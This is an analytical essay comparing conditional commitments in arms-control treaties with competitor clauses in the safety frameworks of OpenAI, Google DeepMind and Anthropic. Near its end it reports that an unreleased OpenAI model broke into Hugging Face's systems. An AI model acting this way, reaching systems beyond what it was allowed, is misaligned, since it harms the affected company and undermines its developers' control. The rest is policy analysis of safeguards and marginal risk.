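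Many governments stated this kind of condition when they ratified. Under the British reservation, reprinted in the U.S. Department of State's *Geneva Protocol*, the ban would cease to bind Britain towards any enemy whose forces, "or the armed forces of whose allies", failed to respect it. A breach by one minor ally could therefore free Britain from the ban towards the whole enemy coalition. A lab's promise that lapses when "any competitor" drops its safeguards has the same weakness, because the least careful company can end it.

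The Protocol has no verification mechanism, and each state judged for itself whether an enemy had broken the ban. According to NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, the treaty's contractual form and the reservations together made it an agreement not to use the weapons first.

Italy had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1928 when it invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Ethiopia joined four days later, so Italy was now bound not to use gas against it. Italy used gas anyway. Ethiopia was then free to reply in kind but had no gas. In the Second World War, by contrast, the main European powers all held stocks and did not use them on the battlefield. The United States had not ratified the Protocol, but President Roosevelt promised in 1943 that it would use gas only if its enemies used it first. Fear of retaliation was not the only reason for restraint, because commanders also disliked gas for being hard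 to aim and slowing an army down. Still, the right to retaliate was more useful to states that had gas than to those that didn't.

Later treaties dropped the condition. The conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) ban these weapons whatever other states do, and Zanders notes that most parties have withdrawn their reservations to the Geneva Protocol to avoid contradicting them. Britain withdrew its reservation in stages, giving up the right to retaliate with biological weapons in 1991 but keeping, for the time being, the right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

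The United States ratified the Protocol in 1975, after a long argument about tear gas and herbicides. The Ford administration held that the Protocol didn't cover them, but it renounced their first use in war except in a few listed situations. Senators asked what would stop a later president from adding to the list. Fred Iklé, the government's arms control director, answered that there was "no formal legal impediment", but that doing so without the Senate would contradict the history of ratification and have grave political consequences. The Senate was relying on a public record of what the promise meant at the time of the vote.

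### An escalator for battleships

The 1936 London Naval Treaty had to restrain its signers while Japan, the rival they worried about most, stayed outside. Japan had given notice in December 1934 that it would leave the older Washington treaty, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The United States, Britain and France wanted to keep the tonnage limit and lower the gun limit to 14 inches, but not if Japan would then build bigger ships or guns.

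The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936) set a different condition for each kind of limit. It capped guns at 14 inches, but the cap would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. Confirming this required no intelligence gathering, because the trigger was the absence of an agreement by a set date. The treaty also specified the new limit in advance.

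The trigger date still put Britain at a disadvantage. Britain felt unable to wait, so it laid down its first two new battleships on 1 January 1937 with 14-inch guns. The Americans started later and fitted 16-inch guns. A careful party that starts production before the trigger can end up bound in practice by a limit that no longer applies.

A signer could exceed the treaty's cruiser limits if it judged that other countries' shipbuilding materially affected its national security, but it had to notify the other signers and give its reasons. They could then exceed the limits too. The treaty capped the larger ships at 10,000 tons, so a signer that used this exception still had a limit to observe.

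Article 25, usually known as the escalator clause, covered battleship tonnage. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits, each signatory could depart from them as far as it thought its security required. The condition concerned actions that Japan might be taking in secret.

In early 1938 London and Washington suspected Japan of building far above 35,000 tons, but they couldn't show it. The American government thought using Article 25 was "open to serious objection" because Washington had no "completely convincing evidence", according to the U.S. Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938). The French said they had been unable to confirm such building with certainty, and warned of the consequences that "the first departure" would have for countries still observing the treaty. Washington would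 have preferred Article 26, a more general provision for changed circumstances that it considered less vulnerable legally, but it gave way.

Lacking evidence, Britain and the United States invoked the clause on 1 April because Japan had given no assurance that it would keep within the limits, The China Mail (1938) reported. Japan explained that an inferior navy could not do without secrecy, according to *Navy Strength*, a newspaper report of that week. That may have been true, and it would apply equally to an AI lab that is behind and doesn't want its rivals to know by how much.

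The signers then had three months to talk before the limits lapsed. France said it would not use the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons. On 30 June the three governments signed a protocol raising the maximum to 45,000 tons. They had been right about Japan, which had laid down the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, the previous November.

The condition in Article 25 had already been met when the Americans hesitated to invoke it. A better clause would have been triggered if a rival refused to answer a formal question within a stated number of weeks. The signers did well to replace the broken limit with a higher one, though the United States had at first wanted no upper limit.

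One party's use of a release clause can also become part of another's reason for a different kind of departure. Under the earlier London treaty of 1930, Britain decided to invoke an escalator clause to convert four cruisers. According to the *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, Japan cited that decision, along with an American suggestion that it use the clause, when it said it was ready to keep extra submarines.

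### Separate promises not to test

In the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, each side made its own public promise rather than agreeing to a common text, and the promises did not match.

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was unilaterally halting nuclear tests, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union" (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower, 1958). The talks opened on 31 October, and the United States stopped testing that day with a test series unfinished. The Soviet Union had resumed testing in September and continued after the talks opened.

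Soviet nuclear tests had plainly met Eisenhower's condition for ending the US test suspension. On 7 November 1958, he declared that the tests relieved the United States of "any obligation under its offer", but that it would continue the suspension "for the time being" and reconsider if Moscow did not stop soon (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958). The Soviet tests stopped. By announcing that the United States was free to resume testing but not doing so, Eisenhower gave the Soviet Union a short time to comply and left no grounds for later claims that he had ignored or invented a breach.

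In August 1959, as the one-year American test suspension neared its end, Moscow promised not to resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did, according to The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959). The promise had no end date. Time observed that the Americans could either test first and accept the propaganda loss or continue the suspension.

On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced that the voluntary moratorium would expire in two days and that the United States would then be "free to resume" testing, but would not do so without announcing it in advance (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). From January 1960, therefore, the United States promised only to give notice before testing, without saying how much. It did not test again until September 1961.

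In February 1960 France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara. Whether France counted was arguable. France was a Western power, but it had never tested before, so it could hardly "resume", and Moscow's pledge had gone on to mention a treaty with only the American and British governments. People also disagreed about what counted as a test. That July, the Soviet delegate in Geneva said that planned American underground research explosions were really weapons development and would free his country to resume.

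The Soviet Union was selective in its objections. When France carried out its fourth test in April 1961, the Soviet delegate did not mention it. The Press' *A-Test by France* (1961) reported that observers attributed his silence to the French Communist Party's orders to support General de Gaulle in the Algerian crisis. Three weeks later, the delegate warned that further tests by France or another NATO country might oblige the Soviet Union to resume testing. France carried out no tests over the summer, but on 30 August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume anyway, and it tested two days later.

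Within the week, the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) emphasised two reasons for the decision: military needs, above all missile defence, and the confrontation over Berlin. It judged that Soviet leaders had probably expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame, leaving the Soviet Union free to test. When no American decision came, they had to choose whether to test without that excuse. If this estimate is right, the conditional pledge restrained Moscow for a while, because testing second would bring less blame than testing first, but it failed once the military reasons for testing grew strong enough.

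No promise had prevented the Soviet Union from preparing its test sites for months, and it then carried out more than 40 tests in about two months. In March 1962 President Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer "an uninspected moratorium" (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962). He also rejected staying ready to test in case the other side broke its word. He said that good scientists would not keep working on an experiment that might never happen, and that a large laboratory could not stand by indefinitely.

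A promise to give notice would have been more useful if it had set a notice period longer than the preparations took, or had required notice once preparations began. Eisenhower's pledge left the United States free to continue weapons research and laboratory experiments, and it did so throughout the suspension. The equivalent question for AI companies is whether a promise not to release a model leaves them free to train it, test it and rent the computers to run it.

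### Notice and stated reasons

Later treaties gave their parties an orderly way to leave. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear tests everywhere except underground, lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give the other parties three months' notice. Most subsequent nuclear treaties used nearly the same words and also required the withdrawing party to state what the events were.

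| Treaty | Notice | Stated reasons required | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | No | Japan, 1934 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 months | No | Nobody |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | Yes, including to the UN Security Council | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | Yes | United States, 2001 |
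| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | 6 months | Yes | United States, 2019 |

The departing state is the only judge of its own supreme interests, so these clauses don't stop a state that is determined to leave. They require it to leave openly, which gives the other parties time to argue with it or prepare. A state that builds forbidden weapons without giving notice has broken the treaty and can't later call this a withdrawal.

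In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003, it announced that it was ending the suspension and that only one day of its notice period remained. The treaty has no rule about suspended notices, and its parties have never formally settled whether North Korea left properly. One sentence requiring a new notice after any suspension would have prevented the dispute.

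### Waiting for every name on a list

Like the assurance contracts described earlier, some treaties bind nobody until enough states have joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear explosions, but it enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. These were the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The rule ensures that no country able to build a bomb can stay out while the others are bound.

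The rule also gave each of the 44 states a veto. India objected from the start to being on the list and did not sign. Neither did Pakistan or North Korea. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and in 2023 Russia revoked its ratification, which left nine of the 44 required ratifications missing. Even if each of 44 states were 95% likely to ratify, and each decided independently, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only about 10%.

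Even in a small group of states, one state's objection can block a treaty. In 1922 the great powers drew up a treaty that banned poison gas and restricted submarines. The US Senate approved it without a dissenting vote, but it also needed French ratification. France objected to the submarine rules, so the whole treaty failed, including the gas ban. The 1925 Geneva Protocol avoided both problems by covering only chemical and bacteriological warfare and by binding each state, from the day it ratified, towards every other state that had already ratified.

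Labs can't easily copy that arrangement. An army can refrain from using gas against one enemy while using it against another, but a company that releases an unprotected model because one competitor did releases it to everybody, which also affects the competitors who kept their promise.

### Going first

A government that doesn't want to wait for others can take a small step itself and see whether they follow. The psychologist Charles Osgood described a method for this, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A government announces a series of modest steps, then carries out the first on schedule, whether or not its rival has agreed to anything. The step should be easy for the rival to check and should leave the government able to defend itself. The government invites the rival to reciprocate however it chooses.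 If it does, the government takes a larger step next. If the rival takes advantage, the government responds firmly but in proportion, then tries again.

Unlike an ordinary conditional commitment, this approach begins with an unconditional step. The step is small enough to limit the danger, so the parties don't have to negotiate over who moves first.

In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and would not be the first to resume. Eight weeks later, the American, British and Soviet governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. In January, Kennedy had postponed underground tests during talks but said that the country had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium" (*Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, 1963). His June pledge only partly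 reversed this opposition to uninspected promises, because countries could detect atmospheric explosions from abroad without inspectors. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to detect.

The largest example came on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked Moscow to match these steps but did not make them depend on a Soviet reply. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. The two governments had signed the START treaty on long-range weapons that July, after about nine years of negotiation.

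Neither side could verify the other's cuts under what became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The governments had not exchanged stockpile figures beforehand, so neither had a baseline for measuring the reductions. American officials have since said that Russia did not keep all its promises, and Russia has disputed this. Bush also had his own reasons to act. An attempted coup in Moscow the month before had raised fears about who controlled Soviet weapons, and the end of the Cold War had left many American weapons with no purpose. The episode shows that matching steps can work quickly when both sides already want to give something up, but it is weaker evidence about steps that require a real sacrifice.

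Amodei promised evaluators ongoing access, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. This exchange follows the same pattern, in which one lab takes a manageable first step that others can observe. Under Osgood's approach, Amodei would have announced the second step at the same time.

### What became of the offer to keep New START's limits

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and was due to expire on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep observing its main numerical limits for one more year, provided the United States did the same and took no steps that would upset the balance of deterrence.

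The numerical condition was clear, but Moscow could have applied the condition about the balance to a missile defence system, a new submarine or almost anything else. Verification had already broken down, as inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The offer also didn't specify what would count as acceptance. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but months passed without a formal American reply.

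New START expired on schedule, leaving the two countries without a bilateral limit for the first time in decades. That day Trump said experts should work on a new and improved treaty instead of extending the old one. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in offering anything further. Russia's envoy in Geneva, an interested party, blamed the Americans for the treaty's end in the state outlet Sputnik.

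In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" and would be long and meticulous (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026), but they set no limits on weapons and no date for talks. China has long resisted formal nuclear negotiations, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

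An offer that needs an answer should include a deadline, the form the answer must take, and what happens if none arrives. Putin's offer left these points open, and Washington made its position clear only on the day New START expired, too late to negotiate. The United States also wanted to include China. A two-party deal looks inadequate when a third party's arsenal is growing, but the two may lose their existing limits while waiting for the third to join.

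### Why an exit can make a promise last

The political scientists B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) that a promise with an exit need not be weaker than one without. Governments that sign a trade agreement can't foresee every domestic crisis. If they must either keep a painful promise or break the agreement, some will break it, and others will never sign. An escape clause lets a government suspend its obligations for a time and then resume them. But using the clause must carry a penalty, or governments would use it whenever they liked.

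Suppose that in one year out of five a crisis makes one of two parties abandon its obligations, whatever the penalty. If the first breach ends the agreement for good, the parties can expect about four years of cooperation. If a clause instead lets the party suspend its obligations for the year and then return, they can expect 16 years of cooperation out of 20. The penalty for suspending has to fall within a range. If suspending gains the party 2 in an ordinary year and 10 in a crisis, a penalty below 2 would tempt it to suspend every year, and a penalty above 10 would make the clause useless to it even in a crisis. Trade agreements can set this penalty fairly precisely, for example by requiring compensation. Arms-control treaties rely mostly on notice, published reasons and the loss of the other side's restraint.

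Barbara Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) examines a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations treaty series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Koremenos found that their provisions varied with the problems the states faced, and that states often made agreements flexible deliberately because they were uncertain about the future. Only about half of the agreements included formal procedures for settling disputes. In the rest, as in most of the arms-control cases above, the parties had not agreed on who would decide whether a condition had been met.

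The sample can't show whether flexibility makes agreements last, because states choose their clauses and may put exits into agreements they expect to be difficult. The model also assumes that parties want to return to the agreement. If a lab suspends a safeguard in a crisis, its customers may get used to the unprotected AI model, which could make the lab reluctant to restore the safeguard.

### Labs are not states

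No inspectors checked compliance with the Geneva Protocol, the test moratorium, the 1936 naval limits or the initiatives of 1991. Battleships are among the easiest weapons to count, yet three governments could not establish that Japan was building one of more than 60,000 tons. These cases weaken the objection that arms control is a poor comparison for AI because states have inspectors, few rivals and weapons that can be counted.

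The visibility of forbidden acts helped these pledges most. Soldiers know when an enemy has used gas, and other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Zanders recounts that the diplomats of 1925 had considered restricting trade in toxic chemicals instead, but many of these had peaceful uses and the delegates had no good way to distinguish them from chemicals meant for weapons. Similarly, anybody can test a released AI model for missing safeguards, but a company's internal use of a model is hidden, as the preparations at the Soviet test sites were, and how outsiders could check it is a separate question. Conditions about public releases will therefore be easier to apply than conditions about what rivals do internally.

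An AI lab has many more rivals than the parties to these agreements did. The naval treaty had three main signers and one outsider that mattered. The moratorium involved three governments, and a single newcomer, France, with four small bombs, was enough to make its terms ambiguous. A capable model can come from a company that has published no safety framework. If a condition refers to "competitors" without naming them or giving a test for who qualifies, each newcomer would create the same ambiguity that France did.

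AI labs also move faster than navies. The 1936 treaty required its signers to announce a new warship's main features at least four months before laying the keel, and the ship then took years to build, so rivals had plenty of time to respond. A three-month notice period, which is short for a treaty, could outlast the AI model it concerns. But because a lab can release a model far more quickly than a navy can build a ship, it loses less by waiting a few weeks to see whether a rival really has dropped a safeguard.

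The comparison is weakest on retaliation. A state that answers gas with gas harms the enemy that used it, and fear of this may deter the enemy from starting. A lab that drops its safeguards because a rival has done so may take some of the rival's customers, but most of the added danger falls on the public. Threatening to drop safeguards therefore deters less than threatening to use gas did, and harms bystanders more. This is a reason to prefer the model of the 1936 treaty over that of the 1925 reservations. The treaty let signers depart from its limits only as far as they judged necessary, and they then agreed on a new ceiling, whereas under the reservations one breach could end the duty altogether.

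## What lab frameworks say about competitors

Three leading AI companies have put something like the naval treaty's escalator clause into their safety frameworks. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. Google DeepMind may count rivals' weak safeguards as a reason to accept the risk of its own release. Anthropic used to have a similar clause, but the provisions about competitors in its current policy are mostly duties that apply when rivals are careful or far behind.

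### Absolute and marginal risk

The case for relaxing a safeguard because of a rival usually depends on counting marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what already exists, rather than absolute risk, which is the risk the model would pose on its own. Suppose one unprotected model on the market creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and a second, equally capable model would raise the chance to 11%, because most people who would misuse it already have the first. The second model's absolute risk is 10%, and its marginal risk is one percentage point.

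The lower figure correctly describes what the world would gain if this lab alone held back, but it treats everyone else's conduct as fixed. If both labs are still preparing to release and each assumes the other will go ahead, each counts its own contribution as 1 point, although together they create a risk of 11%. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" matters because a rival can still cancel a product it plans to launch next month, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

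Marginal risk is also a better argument for relaxing filters on dangerous requests than for relaxing security. Suppose thieves have a 20% chance of stealing a rival's model weights and a 5% chance of stealing the lab's. If the thefts are independent, the thieves have a 24% chance of getting at least one model. If the lab lets its security slip to the rival's level, that chance rises to 36%. So a rival's poor security is a weak reason for a lab to relax its own, at least until somebody has stolen the rival's model.

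A company can also compare its model with what was available on a fixed date. OpenAI asks whether a model helps novices more than the tools of 2021 did, and Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline in its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A rival's new release can't change either comparison. In its February 2025 framework, Meta instead asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once a rival's model can enable the same scenario, the next model no longer does so uniquely. A company using that test may never cross its own threshold, so it doesn't need a competitor clause. In its framework from the same month, Microsoft likewise considered what a model added to the tools available at the time, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

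### Anthropic: from an emergency exception to promises of delay

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped. The example also assumed that AI would help with the defence. A commercial rival that cut back on safeguards would not have qualified. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would explain its case publicly as far as possible.

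In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this exception with a broader footnote. It applied if another frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because doing so would add little to the risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

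The 2023 exception was for stopping a reckless actor, but the 2024 footnote allowed Anthropic to keep pace with one and set no limit on how far it could lower its safeguards. It also let Anthropic act on a forecast that the rival would cross the threshold. Anthropic's changelog describes eleven notable changes in that revision, but the new footnote is not among them.

In version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry, promises a smaller set for itself, and lists three scenarios in which it will do more. The policy no longer has a list of required safeguards that Anthropic can lower in response to a rival's conduct.

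| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises | Does it promise delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | No competitor will soon develop a "highly capable" model | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up with them |
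| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Both promises of delay apply to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic sets that threshold far above the point where its ordinary safeguards begin. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to bring further acceleration. In February 2026, the working test was whether a model could compress two years of the progress seen between 2018 and 2024 into one year. Anthropic revised the test in April and again in July, when it said the threshold had proved difficult to pin down, and each revision also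 changes when the company would have to delay.

Anthropic's policy leaves out the situation that people worry about most. If Anthropic and three rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and only two of the rivals can show that they have the danger under control, Anthropic has made no promise to delay, because it isn't in the lead and not all of its competitors have strong safety measures. One company without them is enough to cancel the promise, as one minor ally's breach was enough under Britain's gas reservation.

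Even then, Anthropic must keep its ASL-3 protections, and it has set itself other goals that apply regardless of what rivals do. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the three scenarios, which commits it only to considering a pause. If it goes ahead in a high-risk period partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, it must explain this in a risk report, describing how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how that affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. It has also promised to disclose when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution to risk is small.

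Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve these reports. When marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve. This is a real check, because the people with the strongest commercial reasons to proceed have to convince somebody else before they can use the marginal-risk argument. However, it applies only if the company admits that the argument was important to its decision.

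### OpenAI: a release clause with four tests

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer has a system of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises the four conditions for doing so. The company must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

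This summary describes a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but under the full framework OpenAI may also respond to a rival that only develops one. An unreleased model can still escape or be stolen, but the public can't get dangerous help from it, so it gives OpenAI much less reason to relax the safeguards on its own public products.

The requirement to be more protective than the rival also constrains OpenAI little if the rival has no safeguards, because almost any precaution would then satisfy it. The only real limit in that case is the finding about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, advises on safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI promises to share information showing that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, but it makes no such promise about its evidence on overall risk.

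OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on a review of rivals' models and public evidence of how well protected they are. The group could find a modest safeguard sufficient because many dangerous models are already available. In that case, the framework does not require a public announcement or safeguards better than the rivals'. A careful drafter would have applied the four tests to this judgment too.

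OpenAI's main argument for the clause is that a rival's unprotected system could raise the baseline risk and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". This is reasonable as far as it goes, since safeguards are burdensome and a company has little reason to keep one that no longer protects anybody. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Filters can also hinder legitimate scientists, since knowledge that helps with a weapon may help with a vaccine. OpenAI presents its conditions as a way to stop a race to the bottom, and they are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which did not require Anthropic to remain safer than the rival.

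When the clause appeared, Fortune (2025) emphasised that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. Previously the company had said it would release nothing above "medium risk". Fortune's description is a little stark, because the clause permits OpenAI to adjust safeguards rather than abandon them. But the clause covers Critical systems as well as High ones, and OpenAI could have excluded the Critical ones. A Critical system could open up new routes to severe harm, so misjudging its marginal risk would do much more harm than making the same mistake with a High system.

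Another objection is that the standard OpenAI would be departing from is itself unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, calls the High standard "super vague" and finds it very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough. OpenAI's public acknowledgement would tell outsiders that something had changed, but to judge whether the change was small, they would need to know which safeguards OpenAI required before and after it.

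OpenAI has since written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. This framework has no provision for relaxing safeguards because of rivals. If the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures. A release that satisfied the competitor clause would still have to pass this test, although OpenAI also judges what level of risk is acceptable.

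The clause may not last. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. During the rewrite, the company tightened its safeguards instead of citing competitors as a reason to loosen them. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold. This is mildly reassuring, but another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so OpenAI would have found it hard to justify loosening its safeguards at the time.

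### Google DeepMind: rivals as one consideration among several

Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models, among other factors, when it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. In the framework's example, those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, so "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The framework has no separate clause on competitors.

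Google's reason, given at the start of the document, is that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. It says its own adoption of them would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This applies to a filter that users can avoid by switching to another company's product, but less to a safeguard against Google's own model acting against its operators. Google does not list rivals' safeguards as a consideration when it assesses that kind of deployment risk.

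Google's framework allows a comparison with rivals on security in every category. Google recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, but may accept a lower one if it judges the existing protection adequate, for example because that protection matches or exceeds the security of similar models. Marginal risk provides the least justification in the case of security, as the theft example above showed.

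Google can therefore make the same concession as OpenAI with fewer conditions. It does not have to rigorously confirm the rival's conduct, announce that it has relaxed anything, or remain more protective than the rival. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, welcomed several other changes but found the new governance section thin. Google says it has allocated responsibilities and has escalation procedures, but it doesn't explain who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

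### The clauses compared

The table compares OpenAI's release clause, Google's treatment of misuse risk, and Anthropic's two promises of delay.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rivals count? | Any other frontier developer | Developers of similarly capable public models; for security, of any similar model | Competitors that have a highly capable model or soon will |
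| What conduct counts? | Developing or releasing a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Offering a model with few safeguards | Being well behind, or having strong safety measures |
| How strong must the evidence be? | Rigorous confirmation | No stated standard | "Clear" or "strong" evidence |
| Who decides? | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | No named person or body | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and Trust too if marginal risk is a major reason to proceed |
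| Do duties move up or down? | Down | Down | Up |
| How far? | Until overall risk would rise meaningfully | As far as Google finds the risk acceptable | Up to a strong argument for safety, or to the level of careful rivals |
| Where is the floor? | Just above the rival's safeguards | No fixed level | ASL-3 protections |
| Does the duty return if the rival improves? | Partly, because OpenAI must stay ahead of the rival | No explicit rule | Yes, once every relevant competitor qualifies |

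None of the three companies names its rivals or gives a test for who is a "frontier developer" or a "competitor". Each can therefore decide at the time whether a small start-up or a foreign laboratory is important enough to change the company's own duties.

Whether a commitment is restored after it has been relaxed depends partly on its wording. OpenAI promises to "keep" its safeguards above the rival's, so if the rival improves, OpenAI must improve too. But if the rival returns to full protection or withdraws the model, OpenAI has not promised to restore its original safeguards by any particular date. Anthropic's promise to delay applies whenever the facts fit a scenario in its policy, so the company would not need a new decision to restore it.

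### Starting high or starting low

A lab can require strong safeguards but allow itself to relax them if rivals are careless, as OpenAI does. Alternatively, it can require weaker safeguards and promise to match its rivals if they are careful, as Anthropic does for highly capable models. With perfect information, both approaches would produce much the same result, with the lab having strong safeguards when its rivals did and weaker ones otherwise.

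Starting with strong safeguards and starting with weak ones lead to different results when a lab isn't sure what its rivals are doing. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the rivals are careful, and the lab has a 50% chance of finding out whether they are. A lab that starts with strong safeguards relaxes them only if it confirms that its rivals are careless, which happens 15% of the time, so it keeps them in the other 85% of cases. A lab that starts with weak safeguards strengthens them only if it confirms that its rivals are careful, which happens 35% of the time. With perfect information, both labs would have strong safeguards 70% of the time. In this example, most of the first lab's protection comes from deciding in advance to keep strong safeguards when it can't tell what its rivals are doing.

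Anthropic expects that it will often know too little to tell whether a scenario applies, and that it will then have to rely on its own judgement. A cautious reader would therefore assume that the promises to delay will apply less often than the scenarios occur.

The higher starting point has a drawback. In 15% of cases, the lab in the example holds back alone because its rivals are careless but it can't prove that they are. Its promise is hardest to believe in these cases because, on the earlier figures, it would gain 10 by going ahead and lose only 5 in reputation. A lab that starts low never has to hold back alone under such a promise. A lab that starts high may also accept weak evidence under pressure if its leaders decide for themselves what counts as rigorous confirmation.

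If a lab starts with strict requirements, outsiders can at least see when it relaxes them. OpenAI, for example, has to announce the change, which gives journalists and regulators something to ask about. A lab that starts with looser requirements and decides its rivals are not careful enough has no new decision to announce, because it continues as before.

Two labs that both start with weak safeguards may also wait for each other. If each promises strong safeguards only once it has strong evidence of the other's, neither has to adopt them first. General upleveling partly solves this, because a single competitor's better safeguard obliges Anthropic to try to match it. But the obligation applies only if the safeguard is affordable, and Anthropic has not promised to delay anything while it catches up.

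### Small concessions that add up

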